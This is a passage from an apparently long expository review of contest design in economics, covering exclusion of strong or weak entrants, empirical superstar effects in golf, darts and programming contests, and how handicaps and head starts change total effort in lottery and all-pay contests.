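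The principle also depends heavily on the rule for choosing the winner. Fang (2002) shows in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* that it does not apply to lottery contests. When three contestants value the prize at 200, 100 and 90, all of them take part and total effort is 76.6. Without the strongest, it drops to 47.4. A lottery gives the weaker contestants some chance however hard the strongest tries, so the strongest does not drive them out to the same extent, and excluding that person removes more effort than the others add.

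Even in an all-pay auction, a designer who can adjust the scoring has better options than excluding the strongest contestant. Gale and Stegeman show that a designer who can require the strongest contestant to win by a set margin should never exclude that person, and *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* reaches the same conclusion for well-chosen handicaps.

The designer also has to know who is strong. *A note on the Exclusion Principle* considers contestants who know each other's values and a designer who knows only the distribution of those values. In that case, reducing the number of contestants doesn't benefit the designer if the distribution has a monotonic hazard rate, a standard condition that the uniform and normal distributions meet.

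*Exclusion in all‐pay auctions* (Fehr and Schmid, 2018) reports laboratory experiments in which excluding the strongest bidder did not benefit the designer, even where it should have in theory. The strongest bidders bid more than predicted, giving up a large part of their expected profit. A wish to avoid losing would explain this in the example above, where the contestant with a value of 200 does equally well on average at any effort up to 100 but removes the risk of losing by choosing 100 every time. That effort alone would exceed the 85.5 that the designer could get by exclusion. The exclusion principle is correct in theory, but it needs a very strict winning rule, a well-informed designer and a favourite who is willing to risk losing, and few real contests are likely to have all three.

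### Keeping out the weak

Organisers more often exclude the weakest entrants than the strongest, by setting a minimum standard or admitting only the best applicants. When skill is private, a minimum standard can raise total effort slightly. Moldovanu and Sela explain that if costs are proportional to performance, no rules work better than a single prize with the right entry fee, and a minimum standard has the same effect as the fee. In the earlier example with five entrants, a minimum performance of 3.1 points keeps out everyone with a skill below 0.5. Those who remain each perform about 0.6 points better, and total effort rises from 66.7 to 67.2. With only two entrants, the best minimum is 25 points and total effort rises more, from 33.3 to 41.7, although nobody qualifies a quarter of the time. Steeper costs can remove the benefit. In Moldovanu and Sela's example with three entrants, one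 prize and costs that rise with the square of performance, the best entry fee is zero.

A designer who can rank applicants by skill in advance can also admit only a fixed number from the top. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, study a designer who chooses this number and the division of the prize money together. The designer also announces a cut-off score, equal to the skill of the best person turned away, so every finalist knows that the others are at least that good. If costs are proportional to performance, giving all the money to the winner maximizes both total and highest effort, but the best number of people to admit depends on which of the two the designer wants to maximize.

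The next table applies their formulas to ten applicants, with skill again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a prize of 100. It also shows what happens if the designer picks the entrants at random.

| Number admitted | Best applicants: total | Best applicants: highest | Random applicants: total | Random applicants: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.8 | 55.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 47.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 |
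| 10 | 81.8 | 45.0 | 81.8 | 45.0 |

Total effort is the same whether the designer admits the best two, the best five or everyone. A smaller final has fewer contestants, but each works harder because they know the others are strong, and Liu and colleagues prove that the two effects cancel exactly. The highest individual effort is greatest with two finalists, and in very large fields it is then a third higher than with no limit. Excluding entrants at random lowers both total and highest effort, because it is as likely to remove strong rivals as weak ones.

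A designer who cares about total effort can therefore choose the size of the final for other reasons, such as the cost of judging. That cost prompted the work by Liu and colleagues, who report that competition on the contest platforms Kaggle and Freelancer rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and that judging every entry is becoming slow and expensive.

It matters whether the designer announces the cut-off. Two earlier models in which finalists learn only that they got in lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests*, conclude that every contestant performs best when the designer admits everyone. To maximize total effort in large contests, *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* recommends admitting at most about 32% of applicants, or about 15% if skill is spread evenly from zero, with equal prizes for all the finalists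 except the last.

Much of this disagreement comes from what a finalist should infer from being admitted. For a finalist to be the weakest of those admitted, everyone turned away must be weaker still, which is unlikely if the finalist has low skill. Sun and colleagues leave this factor out of their formula, so their finalists overestimate the chance that the others are stronger. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* includes it, but with 20 applicants, two finalists and a prize of 100, its formula implies that the ablest possible contestant spends about 222, when they could stay out and spend nothing. The formula also predicts that total effort grows in proportion to the number of applicants even though the prize stays the same. That cannot happen in equilibrium if skill has an upper limit, because contestants would on average spend more than they could win.

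The same five researchers wrote the 2025 and 2026 papers, and in the later one they say that the earlier models often cannot guarantee an equilibrium. The 32% limit is therefore not reliable. The advice to admit two people for the highest effort is better supported, since it also follows from the model with an announced cut-off.

Even so, two finalists are not always best. Liu and colleagues prove that they are for very large fields, and for fields of any size if skill is spread evenly from zero, but give an example of a small field in which a larger final does better. Mistakes in ranking the applicants seem to matter less. In simulations where noise made up 40% of each skill estimate, a two-person final still produced a higher best performance than an open contest.

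A more serious limitation is that performance in this model involves no luck. When nobody knows which approach to a problem will work, each extra entrant adds another chance of a good solution. Boudreau and colleagues describe earlier research on TopCoder which found that adding competitors widened the range of solutions, especially for more uncertain problems. A designer who wants one excellent answer to such a problem may want many more than two entrants, even if most of them try less hard as a result.

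## How people perform against stronger opponents

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns performance, such as a golf score or a programmer's points, which doesn't always reflect effort. A nervous player may try harder and score worse. A runner may go faster because a quick rival sets the pace. Someone who can win only with luck may take a gamble that usually fails, without trying any less. In the models, people are discouraged because a strong entrant reduces their chance of a prize. A drop in performance is good evidence of this discouragement only if the other explanations don't fit.

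### Golfers and Tiger Woods

The best-known field study is Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011), on how professional golfers played when Tiger Woods competed. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) describes an early version, which used every event from 1999 to 2006 on the PGA Tour, the main American men's tour. Brown compared each golfer's scores on the same course with and without Woods, and adjusted for the weather, the prize money and the quality of the other entrants.

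Woods's apparent effect on other players is much smaller after adjustment. In similar data, *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) found that players ranked in the top 20 took 6.0 more strokes per event when Woods played. But unranked players took 3.0 more, probably in large part because Woods tended to enter events on harder courses. Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse* gives Brown's adjusted estimate as 0.8 strokes over four rounds, with the largest effect among the top-ranked players.

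Brown concluded that golfers tried less hard when they expected Woods to win. They might, for instance, practise less or choose clubs less carefully. The early version of the paper contains some support for this. The effect of Woods's presence disappeared when he was in a slump, and Brown found no sign that the other golfers took more risks. Golfers who had to qualify for each event, most of whom had no realistic chance of winning, played about the same with or without Woods. Their scores should have suffered too if the courses had been harder.

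Pressure is harder to rule out. It would also be greatest when Woods was playing well and affect mainly the golfers with a chance of beating him. Several players told Brown that the problem was trying too hard. However, Babington and colleagues cite a study by Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, who used the tour's partly random pairings and found that golfers did no worse when they played alongside Woods. This is evidence against nerves, at least those caused by playing near him. It is not evidence against Brown's explanation, because everyone in the tournament has to beat Woods, whoever they are paired with.

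Connolly and Rendleman questioned in 2014 whether the effect exists at all, arguing that it depended on which tournaments Brown included and how Brown calculated the margin of error. Babington and colleagues then repeated the analysis with their own data. The table shows how many more strokes the top-20 players took when Woods was in the field.

| Estimate | First round | Whole event |
|---|---|---|
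| Brown | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Babington and colleagues, similar tournaments | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Babington and colleagues, more tournaments | 0.68 | 1.09 |

The estimates are all fairly close, but their margins of error are large. Golfers in the same tournament face the same damp grass and hole positions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The 19,892 scores from 268 tournaments therefore contain much less information than the same number of independent scores would. Once Babington and colleagues allow for this, the whole-event estimate of 1.09 strokes has a 95% margin of about 2 strokes either way, and the first-round estimate of 0.68 has a margin of 0.69. They conclude that there is little robust evidence of a superstar effect. But the data are also consistent with an effect as large as the one Brown reported, so the replication does not settle whether the effect exists.

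A large effect would be surprising for most of the field. On the PGA Tour, first place earns 18% of the total prize money, second place 10.8% and 70th place 0.2%. Even an unbeatable entrant pushes each of the others down only one place, so the best of them loses 7.2% of the total prize money and someone in the middle of the field loses almost nothing.

### Skiers, sprinters and swimmers

Babington and colleagues ran the same test on three other dominant athletes: Annika Sörenstam in women's golf, and Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in alpine skiing. They chose sports in which competitors perform one at a time, so that a rival could not physically set the pace. None of the three had a clear effect on highly ranked opponents.

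In women's golf, the top players scored 0.57 strokes better over an event when Sörenstam was in the field, with a margin of error of about 1.8 strokes. This is some evidence against a large effect, since Sörenstam was at least as dominant as Woods.

We can learn very little from the skiing results about the best skiers' times. Highly ranked men were an estimated 1.3 seconds slower in the downhill when Maier was in the race, with a margin of error of more than 4 seconds either way. A tenth of a second can decide a downhill, so the test could easily have missed an effect that mattered.

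The clearest skiing result is that unranked men, the weakest group, were 8 percentage points more likely to finish the downhill when Maier raced. Babington and colleagues suggest that these skiers may have learned from watching better skiers in practice runs. But their times were also about 2 seconds slower, a difference that could be due to chance. One would expect skiers who have stopped taking risks to finish more often and more slowly. Taking fewer risks may be sensible for someone with no chance of a prize, and it would be misleading to call it either better performance or lower effort.

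In side-by-side races, however, people performed better in the presence of a star, according to work by Hill on sprinting and by Yamane and Hayashi on swimming, both cited by Drugov and Ryvkin. But Bilen and Matros found that chess players performed worse in the presence of a star. A fast opponent in a race gives the others someone to chase and shows them what pace is possible, while a strong chess player offers no such help and makes the opponent's decisions harder.

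Babington and colleagues also point to workplaces without a contest, where less productive people often work harder alongside more productive ones. A positive result in a race may therefore combine discouragement with a larger motivating effect from the faster rival. How people are paid can matter too. Brox and Goller cite research by Chan, Li and Pierce on sales departments, where differences in ability improved the firm's results under team pay and hurt them under individual pay.

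### Both sides of a darts match

Golf studies cannot show what the favourite does, because their only favourite is Tiger Woods and they don't measure his effort. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, measured both favourites and underdogs in 4,776 professional darts matches from 2010 to 2020.

Darts avoids several of the complications. Players take turns and cannot interfere with each other's throws. Each leg, or game within the match, is a race to score exactly 501 points, and tactics matter mainly near the end. Brox and Goller therefore looked only at the first nine darts of each leg, when almost everyone tries to score as much as possible. They measured performance by the average score from three darts, which was 102.3 for the stronger player and 97.6 for the weaker. The tournament draw pairs players partly at random, so they could compare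 how the same player performed against opponents of more and less similar ability.

The skill gap was the ratio of the two players' scoring averages over the previous two years. The stronger player was typically 5.5% better. When the gap was 5 percentage points (one standard deviation) wider, the weaker player scored about 0.75 points less and the stronger player about 0.25 points more. For comparison, the darts player Michael van Gerwen improved by about half a point a year while going from an average professional to one of the best in the world.

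Brox and Goller got much the same results when they tried other ways of controlling for each player's own ability. These checks matter because recent improvement could also explain the results. A player who has improved recently will score more and have a larger lead over opponents, even if players don't react to whom they face.

The weaker player's decline fits the discouragement effect, but in the noisy tournament both players should cut back equally, and the stronger player instead improves. This improvement appears only in the first half of the match, where it is about 0.6 points, and only among players in the better half of the world rankings.

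Brox and Goller consider two explanations for why strong players throw better against much weaker opponents. Strong players may choke under the pressure of a close match, so an easy opponent improves their throwing without any change in effort. Or they may dread losing to someone much weaker and concentrate harder to avoid it. We can't tell from the scores alone which is right. The answer matters for designing handicaps, because a closer match could make strong players less accurate either by putting them under pressure or by giving them less reason to concentrate.

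Throwing first is an advantage because the player who starts never has fewer turns than the opponent. Weaker players score 0.69 points more when they start the match, which almost cancels the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the skill gap. The opponent is just as good and just as intimidating either way, so the improvement suggests that weaker players respond to their chances of winning. When the weaker player starts, the stronger player scores 0.23 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and is 7.5 percentage points less likely to win.

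The evidence isn't perfect, because players compete for the right to start by throwing one dart at the centre of the board. Brox and Goller adjust for skill and experience, but someone who wins that throw may just be playing better than usual that day.

The second result is that stronger players scored less when they would face a tougher opponent in the next round, while weaker players did not clearly change. An increase of four points in the next opponent's average, about one standard deviation, went with a drop of 0.25 points in the simplest comparison. A tougher next opponent makes winning the current match worth less, because the win is less likely to lead to further prize money. Lower motivation is the most natural explanation for the drop, since a future opponent cannot set the pace or make the current match any closer.

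### Rivals among programmers

In darts, the opponent's ability mattered. Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2026), in *When Rivalry Backfires*, looked instead at people's history with each other. They studied 16,846 programmers in the upper division of TopCoder, whose reactions to larger fields came up in the last section. TopCoder randomly assigns contestants to virtual rooms, usually of 15 to 20 people, and each person tries to earn the most points in the room. By chance, some people get a room full of strangers and others get a room with several old rivals.

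Grad and colleagues counted two programmers as stronger rivals if, over the previous year, they had often been in the same room, often finished within eight points of each other, and spent many weeks within ten places of each other on the leaderboard. They then averaged each programmer's rivalry with everyone else in the room.

On average, an increase of one standard deviation in rivalry raised a person's score by 4.3 points, or 2% of the average score of 214.5. The same increase raised the scores of programmers one standard deviation above average in skill by 5.5 points, but lowered the scores of those one standard deviation below average by 1.6. The less skilled group were not beginners, since the study excluded the lower division.

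Grad and colleagues explain this with a theory about two states of mind, one focused on possible gains and the other more cautious. According to the theory, rivalry makes people focus on gains, which suits skilled people, who tend to think that way already, but conflicts with the caution of the less skilled. TopCoder allows another test of the theory because it displays each programmer's name in a colour that depends on their rating. The theory predicts that rivalry will hurt people who are about to lose a colour and help people who are about to gain one. More rivalry did lower the score of a programmer of average skill at risk of dropping a colour, by about 4.6 points, but people close to a better colour responded to rivalry much like everyone else.

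The chances of winning do not easily explain these effects, because Grad and colleagues tried to hold those chances constant by adjusting for the ratings of the others in the room. But we cannot tell from the study whether the less skilled tried less hard or made more mistakes. TopCoder rewards speed and gives no points for a program with an error, so someone who rushed to beat an old rival could lose points by trying too hard.

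Grad and colleagues also estimate, less convincingly, that a stronger top competitor in the room lowers a programmer's score by 20 points or more, which would be a much larger version of the Woods effect. The calculation compares people within the same room, who all face the same top competitor, except for the best programmer, who faces the second best. The estimate therefore depends on how the best programmer in each room does relative to the rest. It would also be negative if nobody were discouraged but the best programmers scored a little higher than the formula predicts from their ratings.

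### Contests in which effort is visible

In most laboratory contests, effort is the money a participant chooses to spend. Nerves cannot make someone spend less by accident, as they can spoil a throw, and nobody sets the pace. It is therefore useful that the darts matches agree with the earlier experiments, in which March and Sahm's stronger participants did not clearly cut back and Fehr and Schmid's strongest bidders overspent. The usual account of discouragement seems to describe the weaker contestant more accurately than the stronger one.

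People can also fall behind during a contest, even if they started out equal. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) tested how people respond to this in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*. Two participants competed in a two-stage all-pay auction, and the higher total bid won. Between the stages, some participants learned the other's exact bid, some learned only who was ahead, and some learned only whether the other had bid at least a certain amount.

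Suppose the prize is worth 100, the first-stage bids are 30 and 10, and both participants know this. In equilibrium, each then adds nothing with probability 20%, which is the lead divided by the value of the prize. Otherwise each picks a total at random between 30 and 110. The total can exceed 100 because the first bids can't be recovered, so a participant who has already spent 10 can still gain by spending up to 100 more.

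On average, the leader adds 32 and the other participant adds 48, compared with 50 each without a lead. A lead of 50 reduces these amounts to 12.5 and 37.5. In this model the leader cuts back more because the participant who is behind has to make up the difference before any further spending can help.

Goel and colleagues found that larger leads reduced second-stage bids, but only once the lead was big enough, and by less than predicted. They also found that people who spent more in the first stage spent more in the second. In theory, the earlier spending should make no difference because it can't be recovered. Someone who has already spent a lot may therefore keep going when they would give up under the model.

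Hiding the scores until the end, which a designer might do to avoid discouragement, would have made little difference in this experiment, because total bids were higher than predicted by a similar amount under every kind of feedback. However, this result is for contests between two people for one prize, and Goel and colleagues note that two earlier experiments with public leaderboards reached contrasting conclusions.

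## Handicaps and head starts: how much effort they can add

Organisers often adjust the scoring to help particular contestants. A handicap multiplies scores by different weights, while a head start adds a fixed number of points to a weaker contestant's score. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2016) gives real examples of both. California takes 5% off small firms' bids when it compares offers for highway work, and the University of Michigan added 20 points, on a 150-point scale, to minority applicants' scores. A Canadian research programme combined the two, giving researchers with excellent records a head start and junior scientists' proposals a higher weight.

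To compare handicaps with head starts, take two contestants who value the prize at 100 and 50, and for whom each unit of effort costs 1. Without any adjustment, their total effort is 33.3 in a lottery contest and averages 37.5 in an all-pay auction. The totals below count effort before any weights or free points.

### A handicap in a lottery contest

Suppose the organiser multiplies the stronger contestant's effort by *a*₁ and the weaker contestant's by *a*₂. The stronger contestant's chance of winning is then:

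*p*₁ = *a*₁*e*₁ / (*a*₁*e*₁ + *a*₂*e*₂)

The stronger contestant adds effort until one more unit brings in exactly 1 of expected winnings:

100 × *a*₁ × *a*₂*e*₂ / (*a*₁*e*₁ + *a*₂*e*₂)² = 1

Now multiply both sides by *e*₁. The left side becomes 100 times the product of the two winning chances, and the same steps work for the weaker contestant:

*e*₁ = 100 × *p*₁*p*₂

*e*₂ = 50 × *p*₁*p*₂

*On the Optimal Design of Lottery Contests* (Fu and Wu, 2018) bases its analysis on this relation, which lets a designer choose the winning chances first and then work out which weights produce them.

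Total effort is 150 × *p*₁*p*₂. The chances of winning, *p*₁ and *p*₂, add up to one, so their product is largest when both are ½. With no handicap the chances are ⅔ and ⅓, their product is 2/9, and total effort is 33.3. At even odds the product is ¼ and total effort is 37.5. Whatever the weights are, the stronger contestant puts in twice as much effort as the weaker, so the organiser can make the odds even by counting the weaker contestant's effort double.

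Both contestants try harder under this handicap. The stronger contestant's effort rises from 22.2 to 25 and the weaker contestant's from 11.1 to 12.5. The stronger contestant's expected payoff falls from 44.4 to 25, while the weaker contestant's rises from 5.6 to 12.5.

In the example, the handicap raises total effort by 12.5%, but the gain depends heavily on how much more one contestant values the prize than the other. The best handicap adds less than 1% if one values it 20% more, and 80% if one values it five times as much. Two-thirds of the gain in the example comes from the stronger contestant, who held back without the handicap. In March and Sahm's experiments, the stronger participants did not clearly hold back, so a handicap may add less effort in real contests.

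### The same handicap in an all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the weaker contestant will exert at most 50 units of effort. If a handicap counts that effort double, it yields up to 100 points, which is also the most the stronger contestant would aim for. In points, the two are now equals competing for a prize worth 100, so each picks a score at random between 0 and 100. The average score of 50 takes 50 units of effort from the stronger contestant and 25 from the weaker, for a total of 75, twice the total without the handicap.

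Most of this comes from the stronger contestant's profit, which averaged 50 without the handicap and is now zero. The organiser gains only 37.5 of that, because the weaker contestant, who values the prize less, now wins half the time instead of a quarter. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* proves that no set of weights can do better. The best total is always the average of the two highest prize values.

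The next table shows what happens when the organiser chooses a different weight for the weaker contestant's effort.

| Weight on weaker contestant's effort | Lottery: weaker contestant's chance | Lottery: total effort | All-pay: total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 1.5 | 43% | 36.7 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 37.5 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 60% | 36.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 67% | 33.3 | 37.5 |

In either contest, a weight of 4 produces no more total effort than no handicap, because it makes the weaker contestant as strong a favourite as the stronger one was without it. Using a weight of 3 instead of the best weight, 2, reduces total effort by 4% in the lottery contest and by a third in the all-pay auction. An organiser who can only estimate skill therefore risks losing much more effort in the auction.

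### A head start in an all-pay auction

Now let the organiser leave the weights alone and give the weaker contestant *h* free points. Since the weaker contestant will spend at most 50, nobody needs a score above 50 + *h*. A score below *h* is useless to the stronger contestant, because the weaker one beats it without trying. For any head start up to 50, the stronger contestant picks an effort at random between *h* and 50 + *h*. The weaker contestant behaves exactly as before, making no effort half the time and otherwise picking an effort between 0 and 50. The averages are:

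stronger: 25 + *h*

weaker: 12.5

Each free point therefore adds one unit to total effort, all of it from the stronger contestant. With a head start of 50, the stronger contestant's efforts run from 50 to 100 and average 75, and total effort is 87.5.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose the weaker contestant makes an effort of 20, for a score of 70. This beats the stronger contestant 40% of the time, so the expected winnings are 40% of 50, or 20, which equals the effort. If the stronger contestant scores 70, it wins 70% of the time, and its expected winnings are 70% of 100, or 70, which again equals the effort. Both contestants also break even at every other effort in their ranges.

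A head start of more than 50 is too large. The stronger contestant will not spend more than 100, and with a head start of 60 the weaker one could reach that score by spending 40. The weaker contestant now makes a profit, and the stronger one sometimes gives up. Total effort falls to 72 with a head start of 60 and to 47 with a head start of 75.

The best head start produces more effort than the best handicap because it stops the stronger contestant from making low efforts. Under the handicap, the stronger contestant sometimes makes an effort of only 10 or 20 in the hope of winning, but such efforts are certain to lose under the head start. The head start also leaves the stronger contestant with the same 75% chance of winning as in the unadjusted auction, so the prize still usually goes to the person who values it more, and the organiser collects all of that value as effort.

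### Combining the two

No contestant will exert more effort, on average, than the value they place on the prize multiplied by their chance of winning. If two contestants value the prize at 100 and 50, their total effort therefore cannot average more than 100. Franke and colleagues show that an organiser who uses both handicaps and head starts in an all-pay auction can bring average total effort as close to 100 as desired.

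For example, the organiser might give the weaker contestant a head start of 80 points but count each unit of that contestant's effort as 0.4 points. The weaker contestant's maximum effort of 50 then gives a score of 100. In equilibrium, the stronger contestant's effort lies between 80 and 100 and averages 90. The weaker contestant makes no effort 80% of the time and averages 5 overall, so total effort averages 95. The stronger contestant wins 90% of the time.

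At the extreme, the weaker contestant gets a head start of 100 but their effort counts for nothing, and the stronger contestant wins ties. The stronger contestant then puts in effort of 100, always wins, and gains nothing overall. Franke and colleagues compare this to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The organiser could get the same result with a minimum standard of 100 and no rival.

This is a poor model for most real competitions. If the stronger contestant valued the prize at 95 instead of 100, the offer would require more effort than the prize was worth to them, and nobody would make any effort. Franke and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule that produces the most effort leaves hardly any competition. That makes it unsuitable for an organiser who wants people to take part.

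### Why a head start does little in a lottery contest

In a lottery contest, the holder of a head start uses it in place of effort. Without one, the weaker contestant's best score is 11.1, against a rival who spends 22.2. If the organiser gives the weaker contestant 5 free points, 11.1 remains the best score, because one more point still takes one unit of effort and raises the chance of winning by the same amount at any given score. The weaker contestant now needs an effort of only 6.1 to reach it. The stronger contestant faces the same score as before, so still spends 22.2. Total effort falls from 33.3 to 28.3, and the odds stay the same.

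A larger head start makes the weaker contestant stop trying. The stronger contestant then competes only against the free points and puts in at most 25, which happens when there are 25 free points. That is less than the 33.3 the two put in together without a head start, so this pair is best given none. With two contestants, a head start can increase total effort only if one values the prize more than three times as much as the other. Even then, a handicap does better. Franke and colleagues prove that for every lottery contest with head starts, there is one with weights alone that yields more total effort.

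Fu and Wu extend this to almost any scoring rule in which an extra unit of effort never adds more points than the one before. Among these rules, weights without head starts produce the most total effort. They are also best for any other aim under which more effort is never worse if the odds of winning stay the same. A rule that rewards large efforts more than proportionally can avoid this limit, but it does so by making the lottery contest more like an all-pay auction.

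Economists have also questioned whether head starts belong in the lottery formula. The classic axioms for the formula require everyone's chances to stay the same if they all double their effort, and head starts violate this. Suppose the stronger contestant exerts an effort of 20, and the weaker one exerts 10 and has a head start of 10. Each wins half the time. If both double their effort, the weaker contestant's chance drops to 43%, because the head start is now a smaller share of the total.

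Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, replaces this requirement with a less demanding one about how much each contestant's effort hurts the other. In the example, the stronger contestant's effort cuts the weaker one's chance from 100% to 50%, a drop of one half. The weaker contestant's effort cuts the stronger one's chance from 67% to 50%, a drop of one quarter. The ratio of the two drops is 2 to 1, and it is still 2 to 1 after both double their effort. Yu requires only that this ratio stay constant. For three or more contestants, this and two standard axioms imply that each person's chance is their share of the total score, where a score has the form:

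*b* + *a* × *e*ʳ

Here *b* is the head start and *a* is the handicap, so the formula is less arbitrary than it looked. Yu accepts, though, that head starts in this formula typically do not maximise effort.

### Three or more contestants

In a lottery contest with more than two people, a handicap can also bring in those who would otherwise stay out. Without a handicap, a third contestant who values the prize at 25 makes no effort, because their first unit of effort would add only 0.75 to their expected winnings. Total effort therefore stays at 33.3.

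The relation between effort and the odds still holds in a slightly different form. Each contestant's effort equals the prize's value to them times their chance of winning times their chance of losing, or *v* × *p* × (1 − *p*). The table shows the weights that maximise total effort, calculated from Fu and Wu's formulas.

| Prize value | Weight on effort | Chance of winning | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
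| 100 | 1 | 43% | 24.5 |
| 50 | 1.78 | 36% | 11.5 |
| 25 | 2.91 | 21% | 4.2 |

Total effort is 40.2, compared with 37.5 under the best handicap for the top two alone. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 would give everyone a one-third chance of winning but reduce total effort to 38.9.

Full levelling is best for two contestants but not for three. As a contestant's chance of winning rises, their effort changes at a rate of *v* × (1 − 2*p*), which is zero when the chance is 50%. Shifting the odds slightly between two contestants with equal chances therefore gains nothing. When three contestants each have a one-third chance, all of them would try harder with a better chance, but the one with a prize value of 100 would respond four times as strongly as the one with a value of 25. The organiser gains by shifting the odds towards the stronger contestants until the rate is the same for everyone. In the table,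 this rate is 14.3 for all three.

The same reasoning determines who takes part. If only two people are active at even odds, giving a third a tiny chance of winning barely reduces the first two's effort and adds some from the third, so the best handicap always keeps at least three people active. A fourth contestant would be worth including only if they valued the prize at more than 14.3. The designer leaves out the weakest contestants first.

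In the all-pay auction, by contrast, the best handicap has only the two strongest contestants compete, at even odds, and a third would not increase total effort. In the earlier example of the exclusion principle, with values of 200, 100 and 90, excluding the strongest contestant raised total effort from 75 to 85.5, but the best handicap raises it to 150.

With head starts in an all-pay auction, the organiser can sometimes get more effort by matching the strongest contestant with the weakest than with the one in the middle. If the three value the prize at 100, 50 and 25, giving the weakest a head start of 75 against the strongest raises total effort from 87.5 to 90.6. The weakest contestant does very little, but the strongest must put in at least 75 to have any chance of winning. Franke and colleagues also found cases in which head starts that keep three people active do better than any that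 keep two. When they wrote, nobody had a general solution for the best head starts with three or more contestants, so their results give only a minimum for what head starts can achieve.

That minimum is enough to rank all six combinations of contest and instrument. The ranking in this table holds whenever one contestant is strictly stronger than all the others, regardless of the number of contestants or the size of the gaps between them.

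| Contest and instrument | Total effort, values 100 and 50 | Total effort, values 100, 50 and 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, both | 100 | 100 |
| All-pay auction, head starts | 87.5 | at least 90.6 |
| All-pay auction, handicap | 75 | 75 |
| Lottery contest, handicap | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| Lottery contest, both | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| Lottery contest, head starts | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The ranking assumes that the organiser knows exactly what the prize is worth to each contestant and sets the rules perfectly. The top-ranked combinations depend most on this assumption. A badly chosen head start in an all-pay auction can easily produce less effort than a well-chosen handicap.

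### When only one entry matters

A firm that must use the winning entry in its design competition wants to maximize the winner's effort. This goal can differ from maximizing the highest effort of any entrant, because under a handicap the winner may not be the person who tried hardest.

Fu and Wu work out which weights maximise the winner's expected effort in a lottery contest. If the contestants value the prize at 100 and 50, the weaker one's effort should count 1.46 times, which leaves the stronger one with a 58% chance of winning. Counting it double would level the contest fully and maximise both contestants' efforts, but the weaker contestant, who makes less effort, would also win more often. The best weight balances these two effects. The gain is small in this example, where the winner's effort averages 18.5 with no handicap, 18.8 with full levelling and 19.2 with the best weight.

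If the firm can use the best entry no matter who wins the prize, it should go back to counting the weaker contestant's effort double. The stronger contestant always makes the highest effort in this contest, and spends the most, 25, when the odds are even.

The best number of competitors also depends on the aim. Fu and Wu find that, to maximize the winner's effort, a lottery contest should keep only the two strongest contestants active, however many others there are, because more rivals reduce each person's incentive. An all-pay auction again does better than a lottery contest. For the same pair of contestants, the winner's effort averages 50 in an auction with the double weight and 66.7 in one with a head start of 50.

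*Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023) studies an all-pay auction between two contestants who do not know what the prize is worth. The organiser may have some information about its value. To maximise total effort, the organiser should share it with both contestants or neither, and use a handicap that exactly offsets any difference in skill. To maximise the winner's effort, it can be better to tell only one contestant and count that person's effort for less, even when the two are equally skilled.

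Suppose that the prize is equally likely to be worth 100 or 10, the organiser knows which, and the contestants are equally skilled. If the organiser treats them alike, total effort averages 55 and the winner's effort averages 36.7. If the organiser instead tells one contestant the value and counts only half of that contestant's effort, the informed contestant gives up when the prize is worth 10 and tries very hard when it is worth 100. The winner's effort rises to 37.5, a gain of only 2% for a lot of unfairness, and total effort falls to 50. Deng and colleagues also find that neither measure works without the other, so an organiser who cannot keep the value secret has no reason to bias the scoring between equals in this model.

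### Favouring one of two equals

Drugov and Ryvkin (2016), in *Biased Contests for Symmetric Players*, look for other cases in which an organiser should favour one of two equal contestants. They first show that, under most common scoring rules, a slight bias barely changes total effort. In a lottery contest between two people who value the prize at 100, for instance, counting one person's effort 10% more lowers total effort only from 50 to 49.9. Larger biases do matter and can help in three situations.

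One involves the cost of effort. Suppose a rule counts one contestant's effort 20% more and the other's 20% less, in a noisy tournament where the difference in luck follows a uniform distribution. This changes the value of an extra unit of effort to each of them exactly as the skill gap did in the earlier cost-curve example. Total effort therefore rises by 4% if marginal cost rises only with the square root of effort, but does not rise if marginal cost rises in proportion to effort or faster. In Drugov and Ryvkin's version, costs are so low that the contestants put in more than the contest is worth to them and would do better to make no effort. Doubling the cost fixes this and leaves the gain at 4%.

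A bias can also increase effort when equal luck is unlikely. For example, two golfers might play at different times of day, and one of them, at random, gets bad wind that adds about five strokes to their score. Extra effort will rarely change the result, because the luckier golfer will usually win by a wide margin. If the organiser gives one golfer a head start of five strokes, the match is close whenever that golfer gets the wind, and effort then matters. A bias cannot increase effort in this way if each contestant's luck comes independently from the same distribution, so the effect is probably uncommon.

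In the third, more practical situation, the contestants may know which of them is much stronger while the organiser cannot tell them apart. Suppose that their prize values are 100 and 10, and the organiser chooses one of them at random and counts that person's effort tenfold in a lottery contest. Half the time this helps the weaker contestant, which evens the contest and raises total effort to 27.5. Otherwise it makes the contest more lopsided, and total effort falls to 1.1. The average of 14.3 is still well above the 9.1 without a handicap, because such an unequal contest has little effort to lose. With values of 100 and 50, however, counting a random contestant's effort double lowers average total effort from 33.3 to 30.8.

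### When help hurts the people who receive it

In the cases covered so far, a handicap on the strongest contestant has never harmed the others. *Preferential Treatment may Hurt* (Kirkegaard, 2010) shows that such a handicap can harm them when the organiser favours a group whose members differ in skill, because the favoured contestants also compete with one another.

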